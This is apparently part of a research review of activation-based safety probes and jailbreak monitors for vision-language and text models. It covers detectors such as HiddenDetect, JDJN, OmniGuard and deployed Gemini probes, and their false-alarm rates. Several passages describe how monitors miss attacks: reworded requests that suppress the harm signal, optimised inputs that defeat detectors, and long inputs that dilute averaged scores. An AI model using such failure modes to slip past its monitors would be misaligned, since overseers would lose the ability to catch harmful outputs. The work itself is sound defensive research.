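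A related method already works in vision-language models. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reads the hidden state at every step of the answer and switches on a safety adapter when it predicts the next words will be unsafe. To check that the detector responds to the answer and not only to the request, they gave Qwen3.5-9B each request twice, once with a safe opening to the answer and once with an unsafe one. The detector caught 92% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. However, this test used only text requests. The safe openings also refused or redirected the request while the unsafe ones showed willingness to help, so the detector may have learned to recognise compliance instead of harm.

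Even a real harm signal during the answer might come only from the model reading the text. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for this in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked five vision-language models to classify them. LLaVA and ShareGPT4V were both right more than 95% of the time. The models did about equally well with and without the image, and ShareGPT4V was judging another model's answers, so recognising harm in an answer requires neither seeing the image nor having written the text.

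If the request only says "perform this activity" and the answer explains how to hack a bank account, the model must have got the idea of hacking from the image. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing the answer gradually moves information from the image into text, where the model recognises harm more easily. This would explain how a model can miss the harm in a picture and then recognise it a few words into the answer. Researchers could test this by giving the same answer to the text-only backbone. If the harm signal were equally strong there, the model would not need the picture to produce it.

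Some harmful answers never mention the harm, such as advice on shutter speeds for someone photographing trains from the track. On MSSBench, where only the scene makes a request unsafe, a model that always answers scores 50%. Ma and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 52.3% to only 56.9% when they let the detector decide when to switch on the adapter. With the adapter always on, the score was 66.1%, but the model also refused more harmless requests and lost general ability. The detector apparently missed many answers that the adapter could have corrected.

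## Does a successful probe show that the model itself recognises the harm?

A successful probe does not by itself show that the model recognises harm. The probe may be detecting harm, but it may also be detecting the topic or wording of the request, the style of the picture or the dataset the input came from.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that safety information "already lives" in the hidden states. Its probes detected harmful content from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks.

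Such a score shows recognition only if the probe responds to harm itself, rather than to something that accompanies it, and if the model, rather than the probe, identified the harm. These probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of the model's hidden states needs only 4,097, so they may be doing part of the identification themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. If it does well on those too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model identified the harm.

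Even real information about harm may go unused, as at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni.

### A probe that never reads harm

Suppose a researcher takes harmful inputs from one dataset and harmless inputs from another. Nearly all the harmful ones are questions, and nearly all the harmless ones are instructions, such as "Write a poem about spring". Suppose the probe learns only to tell questions from instructions, so it calls every question harmful.

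| Invented test set | Phrased as questions | Called harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same source as training | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmless, same source as training | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Harmful, new source | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless, new source | 10% | 10% | 90% |

If a probe's harmful and harmless training examples come from two different sources, it may separate them by phrasing rather than harm. Testing on held-out examples from the same sources won't reveal this. The hidden states may still contain a clear sign of harm, but phrasing separates the training examples just as well. A probe could also rely on picture style if the harmless inputs were photographs and the harmful ones were generated scenes, as in the data Wei and colleagues used.

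In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe real probes that behave much like this one. They trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state in seven text models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but between 0% and 43% accurate on HarmBench and AdvBench, two harmful datasets they had not seen.

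A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this. In six of the seven models, the classifier trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of harmless instructions from a new dataset, Dolly, than of harmful requests from HarmBench. In Gemma 3 27B, it flagged 10.2% of the Dolly instructions and none of the HarmBench requests.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful words in requests but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original requests still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions in a different style, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Some of the substitutions produced odd English, which may have contributed to the errors, but the classifiers clearly could label a request as harmful without any harmful content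 in it.

### How much survives on new data

Training on more varied data makes the drop much smaller. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of ordinary prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails. It trained linear probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.912 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 points.

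An AUROC of 0.912 is far above chance, so much of the signal these probes use carries over. But that signal is hard to separate from the dataset of origin, which another classifier identified from the hidden states with 89% accuracy. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those useful for detecting attacks. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, failed to close the gap.

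A new dataset can still share topics with the old one. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) therefore built 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one request might involve adapting malware for an attack, and the other analysing it during an authorised investigation. He used AdvBench and Alpaca to learn directions in five text models, then applied them to the main set of 70 pairs without changing the threshold.

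The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. They caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which sound dangerous. A good result on such requests therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can separate harm from topic.

Schwarz's results also show that the original probes had missed usable information. These probes scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of the matched pairs. New probes trained on the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 in the three models he tested, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs reached 0.955 with the same training, which means that much of the remaining difference was visible in the wording.

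*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of information beyond wording. Probes trained on one source and tested unchanged on another reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-based classifier. This contrasts sharply with the failures that Wang and colleagues found, although one external source is a limited test.

Asking the model to judge the request can also make a probe transfer better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) followed each request with a short instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. On unseen datasets, this raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to perfect. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well. The instruction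 can't add information about the request, so it must make the existing information easier for the probe to read. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe reads actual harmfulness.

### Reading the decision instead of the harm

A probe can also transfer well because it reads the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues describe a probe's score as a mixture:

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

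$J$ is a judgment of the request, $P$ is the model's inclination to refuse it, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Because harm and refusal usually occur together, a score that mostly reflects $P$ can appear to detect harm very well.

The training labels affect how closely a probe follows refusal. At the end of the prompt, linear probes trained on 100 examples of each class partly followed each model's own refusals, with a $\Pi$ of 0.25. With 2,000 examples of each class, labelled by harm regardless of what the model did, $\Pi$ fell to 0.12. Latent Guard's original training method uses only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. At the end of the prompt, the resulting score was indistinguishable from an ordinary refusal direction.

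One hidden state can contain information about both whether a request is harmful and whether the answer will be unsafe. Li, Yang and colleagues describe a request to Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which the model refused. At the same layer and token, a probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, and a probe for unsafe answers gave 0.069. Among harmful requests alone, the unsafe-answer probe separated those that would get unsafe answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.973. Because all of these requests were harmful, the probe could not have separated them by detecting harmful requests in general.

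### Controls for a probe

Each alternative explanation calls for its own control:

| What the probe might read | Control |
|---|---|
| Topic | Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject |
| Wording or length | A classifier that sees only the text or its length |
| Picture style | Harmful and harmless pictures of the same kind, with the same request |
| Dataset of origin | Tests on whole datasets left out of training |
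| One kind of harm | Tests on categories of harm left out of training |
| The decision to refuse | Harmful requests the model answers, and harmless ones it refuses |
| Patterns the probe memorises | The same probe trained on shuffled labels |

These controls matter because shortcuts can be hard to notice. In an earlier test by Li, Yang and colleagues, item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. They fixed both problems in a later study. In another test, the length of Llama's answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.995.

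Tests on inputs with images need controls for the picture as well as the text. The neutral request in Li and colleagues' search for visual safety neurons controls for wording, but not for differences in style between the harmful and safe pictures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests probes for Google's own models on data that always differ in kind from the training data. The test data include legitimate requests close to the harmful ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

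None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention with a random control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that even then, ablating one direction does not test whether a model needs the information. It may remain along other directions, where a newly trained probe could still find it.

### When a probe finds nothing

Conversely, a failed probe does not show that the model has missed the harm. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether requests were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly, including requests from the two harmful datasets on which the probes had failed. So the models could recognise the harm, at least when asked.

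A failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen point, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. The choice of token can greatly change the result. In Fomin's tests on Llama, probes caught 65% of HarmBench requests at the last token of the prompt and 43% at the last token of the user's message. For a set of emails with hidden instructions, they caught 29% at the end of the prompt and 71% at the end of the message. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) likewise found that a safety signal separated harmful from harmless answers much better while the model was writing them than after they were complete.

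The information may also take a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose a picture shows one of two medicines, and a user who is allergic to one of them asks how much to take. Write $x = 1$ or $-1$ for the medicine and $y = 1$ or $-1$ for the allergy, so that the request is dangerous when $x = y$. A linear probe gives the score

$$s = w_1 x + w_2 y + b$$

The two dangerous cases and the two safe ones have the same average score, $b$, so no choice of weights can put both dangerous cases above both safe ones. A non-linear probe could multiply $x$ by $y$ and classify every case correctly, but it might then be making a connection between the medicine and the allergy that the model had not made.

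Non-linear probes have not helped much with text. On unseen datasets, Fomin's small neural network scored an AUROC of 0.841 in Llama, against 0.912 for the linear probe. The question is more open for pictures. Zou and colleagues' linear probes did poorly at the last token, but the model could still represent the harm elsewhere or in a form that linear probes miss.

### What a successful correction proves

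A correction that brings back refusals may show that the model had recognised the harm all along, depending on what happens to harmless requests. In the invented results below, an image lowers the refusal rate, and two corrections raise it again.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| With image | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| With image, correction A | 90% | 56% | 1.13 |
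| With image, correction B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

The two corrections would score equally on a test with only harmful requests. But correction A only lowers the refusal threshold, so the model refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike and separates them no better than before, while correction B restores refusal selectively.

Selective restoration is good evidence that information about harm had survived, provided the correction is the same for every input. D'Incà and colleagues' correction for images, for example, subtracts one vector from every hidden state, which can't create a difference between harmful and harmless requests. If the model's refusals distinguish the two better afterwards, the later layers must be making better use of a difference that was already there. This reasoning fails if the correction adds information, as ShiftDC's does by taking its safety score from a caption.

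A failed correction would show only that this correction did not use the harm information, not that the information was lost. The harmless requests also have to match the harmful ones in topic and wording. Otherwise, a model that refuses any alarming subject could appear to refuse only harmful requests.

Few tests of corrections meet these conditions. The tests of JRS-Rem, for instance, did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues removed the average shift caused by a blank image from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model refused fewer harmless requests, which shows that such a shift can affect caution even when there is no harm to detect.

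### Removing the image's shift in five models

The July 2026 audit by Yin and colleagues is the broadest test of such corrections. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, each at an early, a middle and a late layer, for 15 combinations in total.

The average shifts caused by harmless and jailbreak images pointed in similar directions in all 15 combinations, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Yin and colleagues conclude that the size of the shift, not its direction, distinguishes the two kinds of image.

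That conclusion holds only for the average shift. Position along the shared direction separated jailbreak images from harmless ones with an average AUROC of just 0.66. Probes on the whole hidden state reached 0.988, and removing the shared direction made almost no difference to them. Most of the information that distinguishes the images must therefore lie along other directions, and it may still be about picture style rather than harm.

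To correct the hidden state, the researchers subtracted the average direction of the shift from harmless images:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) - \lVert \Delta h(x) \rVert \, \hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is that direction, scaled to length one, and $\lVert \Delta h(x) \rVert$ is how far a harmless image moves the hidden state of the same request. They used only harmful requests that the model refused as text, and attached jailbreak images to them.

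The correction raised refusal in all 15 combinations. It raised refusal clearly more than a random change of the same size in 13 of them, all except the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-2B. After a strict adjustment for the number of comparisons, that count fell to 11. The effect grew with depth in every model, from 6–29 percentage points at the early layer to 54–79 at the late one.

A separate run compared this correction with three others. The first subtracted the difference between the average shifts from jailbreak and harmless images, and the second used a refusal direction learned from text. The third did not change the hidden states but told the model emphatically to ignore the image. The table shows refusal rates in per cent at the late layer of each model.

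| Model | No correction | Image shift removed | Jailbreak-specific part removed | Text refusal direction | Told to ignore image | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 70.8 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 76.9 | 47.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 50.8 | 44.6 | 66.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 89.6 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
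| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 53.2 | 68.1 | 76.6 | 23.4 |

No correction worked best in every case. Removing the jailbreak-specific part worked best in both LLaVA models and Qwen2-VL-2B, but at Pixtral's early layer it lowered refusal from 26% to 17%. Yin and colleagues loosely based the two additional hidden-state corrections on ShiftDC and CMRM, so the results don't show how well the original methods would perform.

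The directions are also specific to each model. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral have hidden states of the same length, so the researchers could swap directions between the two models. The two models' directions were almost at right angles (cosine similarity of at most 0.04), and swapping them did not restore refusal in either model.

It is less certain how large the benefit is than that it exists. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the image shift gave a refusal rate of 62% in the main test, 35% in the comparison run and 33% in a test of different strengths. These rates were measured by matching refusal phrases, a method that overstated the average benefit compared with using a judge model.

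Two results suggest that the correction works at least partly by pushing models towards refusal. The image shift overlapped with the text refusal direction in all 15 combinations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35, and Yin and colleagues interpret both directions as movement from refusal towards compliance. Refusal also kept rising as the correction got stronger, reaching 72.5% at twice the normal strength. At that strength, the correction probably did more than undo the image's effect, pushing the hidden states well past their text-only position.

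The audit can't show whether the correction also restores the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, because it measured refusal only on harmful ones. Its other test used multiple-choice questions about images, and removing the shift lowered scores by at most 2.6 percentage points in English. This shows that the models could still use the images, but not whether they had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

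## What can a monitor that reads activations catch?

A monitor that reads activations can catch much of the harm that a model recognises but doesn't refuse, if it reads a signal that the jailbreak doesn't suppress. It will miss much of the harm that the model fails to detect. Several detectors for vision-language models do well on standard attacks, but researchers have mostly tested them on too few harmless inputs to know how many false alarms they would raise in ordinary use.

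How many of these failures a monitor catches depends on why the model failed to refuse. In an invented example, a model answers 100 harmful requests it should have refused, and it recognised the harm in 70 of them. A monitor catches 95% of those 70 and 30% of the other 30.

| Invented example | Requests | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognised | 70 | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Harm not recognised | 30 | 9 | 21 |
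| Total | 100 | 75.5 | 24.5 |

The monitor can catch some requests whose harm the model missed because it has a classifier of its own. That classifier may connect two facts that the model left unconnected, or it may simply react to a suspicious type of picture. With $p$ for the share of failures in which the model recognised the harm, the overall detection rate is

$$R = 0.95\,p + 0.30\,(1 - p)$$

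If the model had recognised the harm in only 30 of the 100 requests, the same monitor would catch 49.5% instead of 75.5%. Even if the monitor caught every request the model recognised as harmful, the total would rise only to 51%.

### Which signal, and where to read it

A monitor that reads the refusal signal may miss the same harmful inputs that the model fails to refuse. Latent Guard avoids this by reading the harm signal, which some jailbreaks leave intact. But a harm monitor can also miss attacks, such as the reworded requests that Chua and colleagues tested, which suppressed the harm signal in the prompt but not the refusal signal. A monitor that reads both signals could therefore catch jailbreaks that suppress only one of them.

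Ordinary tests can make a monitor look effective even if it misses many of the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a monitor flags those 900 and 50 of the other 100. Its detection rate is 95%, but it catches only half of the requests that the model didn't refuse. To measure what a monitor adds to refusal, researchers have to test it on harmful requests that the model answered.

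What a monitor can catch also depends on where in the prompt it reads activations. If it reads them at the end of a written request, an image that follows doesn't change the score, so the image can't hide harm stated in the text, but the monitor can't detect anything in the image either. To cover implicit harm as well, it would need a second reading at the end of the prompt, where the image can shift the score. A threshold set on text may then be wrong, as in Gemma 3, where even harmless images shifted the score towards refusal.

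If the model doesn't detect the harm at either position, its activations on the input give a monitor little evidence of it. Developers then need a check during or after the answer, when the harm may be apparent in the model's own words. In the example, an answer check that caught 80% of the 24.5 missed requests would still miss about five. An 80% catch rate would be optimistic for answers that never mention the danger, such as camera advice for someone standing on a railway track.

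### Refusal words in the middle layers

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a detector that looks for signs of refusal before the model writes anything. It converts the last input token's hidden state at every layer into token scores, then checks how closely those scores match a list of refusal words.

They compiled the list from the answers that models gave to harmful requests with images. They then added any related token that ranked among the top five at some layer. With $r$ for a vector that has a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for every other token, the strength of the signal at layer $\ell$ is

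$$F_\ell = \frac{(W h_\ell) \cdot r}{\lVert W h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. The detector adds up this strength over a range of layers and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues compared six harmful prompts with six harmless ones. The gap between the two groups grew in the middle of the network and shrank towards the end. They kept the layers where the gap was larger than at the final layer, which were layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B. For harmful text inside images, the AUROC was 0.830 with these layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the layers they had left out.

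The fading gap fits the idea that a model can recognise harm and still answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect the danger and that later layers dilute the signal as the model prepares a relevant answer. If so, a monitor could read the signal in the middle layers before it fades.

The table shows the detector's AUROC on three models. XSTest and the text jailbreaks contain no images.

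| Model | XSTest | Text jailbreaks | MM-SafetyBench | Harmful text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

On LLaVA, monitoring hidden states scored 0.922 on average, compared with 0.798 for GradSafe, which examines gradients instead. The lead was similar on the other two models.

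The image results may overstate how well the detector recognises harm. All the harmless images came from the general-ability test MM-Vet, so they differed from the harmful ones in style and in the kind of question asked. Several of the six harmful prompts used to choose the layers also closely resemble the test attacks, so those attacks weren't entirely new. XSTest gives a harder comparison because its harmless requests sound dangerous, but it tests only text.

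HiddenDetect also measures more than refusal. Its final list of 20 tokens includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "criminal", "deadly", "illegal" and "harmful". A high score could mean that the model is more likely to apologise or that it has recognised a dangerous subject. Including the harm-related words may help explain why the detector finds a signal in jailbreaks at all. In the AEGIS study of audio models, Liao and colleagues made the same conversion but counted only words that open a refusal, and found that their probability was near zero.

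In Jiang and colleagues' own analysis, the signal was weaker for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests and peaked in later layers, especially when the input included a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked later. The detector therefore has the weakest signal in the cases where refusal is most likely to fail.

### A harder test on successful attacks

*From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested HiddenDetect using only attacks that had succeeded. It allowed each detector to flag at most 5% of the harmless inputs from MM-Vet. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, HiddenDetect caught 33.5% of the attacks from the mixed collection JailBreakV, 55.2% of FigStep's images of harmful text, and 34.0% of a third set, whose images researchers had altered by optimisation.

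These results differ from the earlier scores partly because the measure is different. If the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.846 means catching only about 42% of harmful inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The 55.2% for FigStep is therefore no worse than the original result for harmful text in images. The result for JailBreakV is harder to reconcile with the near-perfect score on MM-SafetyBench. The two groups used different versions of LLaVA and different attacks, which may explain part of the gap. A detector that partly relies on signs of refusal should also do worse when every test input has already got past refusal, and Jiang and colleagues don't describe selecting attacks by success.

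### Neurons that help an attack succeed

Gan and colleagues' own detector, JDJN, looks for signs of the jailbreak itself. They began with harmful inputs that a model had answered and searched for the neurons whose removal would make it refuse. For a layer with output $o$, they trained a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron:

$$o' = (1 - m) \odot o, \qquad \min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + L_{\text{sorry}}(o')$$

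The symbol $\odot$ means each neuron is multiplied by its own factor. $L_{\text{sorry}}$ is small when the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sorry", and the other term penalises masks that suppress many neurons. The researchers called neurons with a mask value above a threshold "JailNeurons". With their settings, these neurons made up less than 2% of the total.

In LLaVA, suppressing the JailNeurons in a single layer raised the average probability of "Sorry" on 500 successful attacks from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.46, depending on the layer. Suppressing five times as many random neurons raised it to at most 0.005, so the effect depends on which neurons are suppressed. The researchers had chosen the JailNeurons for this effect, so some rise was expected.

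The detector feeds the values of the JailNeurons from layers spaced evenly through the model to a linear classifier, which Gan and colleagues train on jailbreaks and harmless inputs. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks it caught with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on MM-Vet.

| Detector | JailBreakV, LLaVA | FigStep, LLaVA | Altered images, LLaVA | JailBreakV, Janus-Pro | FigStep, Janus-Pro | Altered images, Janus-Pro |
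|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDJN trained on JailBreakV | 99.7 | 100 | 94.2 | 99.6 | 100 | 85.3 |
| JDJN trained on FigStep | 73.2 | 100 | 52.4 | 83.8 | 100 | 77.6 |
| HiddenDetect | 33.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

The altered images are a better test of unseen attacks than FigStep, because JailBreakV already includes examples from FigStep. The version trained on JailBreakV also caught 100% of the altered images in Qwen2-VL and 94.5% in MiniGPT-4. Training on FigStep alone worked much worse in LLaVA, so the variety of attacks in the training data seems to matter as much as the choice of neurons. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that avoids learning the features of particular attacks. It reports a consistently higher AUROC on unseen attacks than earlier detectors achieved.

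Choosing the neurons mainly reduced false alarms. When Gan and colleagues used every neuron in the same layers of LLaVA, the classifier still caught 87.4% of the altered images, but it flagged 44.2% of ordinary written prompts. JDJN flagged 1.9% of them. Its false-alarm rates varied widely with the type of harmless input:

| Harmless inputs | LLaVA | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0% | 0% |
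| MM-Bench, multiple-choice questions about images | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary written prompts | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| ScreenSpot, tasks with screenshots | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| AndroidControl, tasks on a phone | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| XSTest | 17% | 9% |
| OR-Bench | 39% | 28% |

Gan and colleagues reasonably regard XSTest and OR-Bench as stress tests that don't represent everyday use. But the harmless requests in them contain no jailbreak, so a detector that responded only to the bypassing of refusal shouldn't have flagged them. JDJN apparently reacts to alarming subjects too. For example, it wrongly flagged a request to list key events of the Second World War.

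The choice of harmless training data also had a large effect. When Gan and colleagues trained LLaVA's detector with MM-Bench instead of MM-Vet, it flagged 34.6% of ordinary written prompts. They suspect the detector had learned superficial cues, such as whether the input included an image. A detector that looks for signs of an attack would also find few of them when an ordinary photograph and an innocent question are dangerous only together, and the tests included no such cases.

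### Harm across languages, images and speech

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tried to read harm in a form that doesn't depend on the type of input. They looked for the layer at which a model represents the same content most similarly across languages, or across text and images. For $N$ matched pairs, such as captions $a_i$ and pictures $b_i$, each layer gets the score

$$U = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \cos(a_i, b_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

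Verma and colleagues score each layer of a model by how much more a picture resembles its own caption than it resembles other captions. The best layer was 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B, a vision-language model, and 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni, which takes speech. They average the hidden states over all the tokens at that layer and train a small neural network to classify the average as harmful or harmless. The labels describe the input, regardless of how the model responded, so the detector is closer to a harm monitor than to a refusal monitor.

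The language results support the idea of a shared harm signal. Verma and colleagues translated text benchmarks into 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers and trained the classifier on half of them. It was 81.9% accurate on the other half, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard, a separate safety model they had fine-tuned on the same languages.

Verma and colleagues trained the image classifier on images and the speech classifier on speech, so these tests don't check whether the signal carries over in the same way. They used the shared representation only to choose the layer. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on text and apply it unchanged to images.

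OmniGuard averaged 95.4% accuracy on six sets of harmful images paired with requests, compared with 88.7% for VLMGuard, another detector trained on the same data. OmniGuard was right on 92.2% of the inputs in VLSBench, where the text seems harmless and the harm depends on the picture. This suggests that activations contain useful information about implicit harm, even if the model doesn't connect the picture with the request.

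Verma and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for OmniGuard on images. The image sets they describe consist of harmful inputs, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The training data also contained far more harmful examples (3,024) than harmless ones (517). OmniGuard caught only 0.4% of images that contained encoded harmful text, so it doesn't flag everything, but it may still flag many harmless photographs.

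For speech, the monitor's accuracy was 98.9% on AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, and 82.0% on a collection of online comments that includes harmless ones. The training data and both test sets used synthetic speech.

New forms of attack could also defeat the classifier until it had seen examples. When the researchers disguised text requests as computer code, its accuracy began close to 50% but rose to almost 100% after fewer than five examples. Developers can therefore update activation monitors easily once they know about an attack, though this doesn't help against its first uses.

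Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OmniGuard may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand the text, image or sound. Across languages, it tended to do better where the model was better at telling positive from negative sentiment. For some languages, though, it detected harm fairly well even where the model judged sentiment little better than chance. A monitor can therefore sometimes extract information that the model doesn't use well, which is why the invented monitor above catches some harm that the model doesn't recognise.

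### Probes in a deployed system

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings informed the activation probes Google DeepMind now runs in versions of Gemini available to users. The study covers requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probes read only the input, and it leaves probes on the model's answers to future work. The test data categories it lists are short prompts, long prompts, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks, with none for images or audio. The deployment shows that activation probes are practical, but not whether they work on multimodal inputs.

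Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole conversation again. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The study also cites work by Cunningham and colleagues that found probes promising and inexpensive for detecting misuse and jailbreaks.

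Long inputs caused the most trouble. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, it can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. For example, if 20 tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99, well on the harmless side. The DeepMind researchers therefore designed probes that take the highest score, or the highest average within a short window. An image can add thousands of visual tokens to a short request, so a detector that averages over all tokens, as OmniGuard does, could have the same problem.

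They also combined the probe with a language model. With $s$ for the probe's score and two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the combined system works as follows:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

When the probe forwarded 8% of inputs to the language model, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. This arrangement helps with uncertain cases but not with harm that leaves no trace in the activations, because the probe gives such inputs a low score and doesn't forward them.

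Inputs optimised against such detectors can defeat them, and the DeepMind study reports that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of these attacks.

### When harmful requests are rare

The DeepMind researchers gave false alarms the most weight when they set their thresholds. The reason is that nearly all requests to a popular model are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many alerts. With $\pi$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

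$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million requests then give these results:

| | Requests | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

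No published result for vision-language models comes close to showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,500. JDJN detects 94.2% of altered images and raises false alarms on 1.9% of ordinary prompts. At those rates, about 1 in 200 of its alerts would be correct. It raised no false alarms on MM-Bench, but with only 200 inputs tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Researchers would need to test more than 30,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm to show a rate below 1 in 10,500.

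Even rare kinds of harmless request can cause many false alarms. If 1% of ordinary requests resembled those in OR-Bench, JDJN's 39% false-alarm rate on them would produce about 3,900 false alarms per million requests. Doctors, security researchers and novelists might send such requests every day, so the errors would mainly affect particular groups of users.

A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if an alert leads to another check instead of a blocked answer. If a second check also detected 95% of harmful requests and flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests would remain, so nearly half of the final alerts would be correct. Independence is unlikely if both checks read the same request, since the same alarming words could trigger false alarms in both. A check that reads the answer uses different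 evidence, such as whether a question about poisons led only to advice on storing cleaning products safely.
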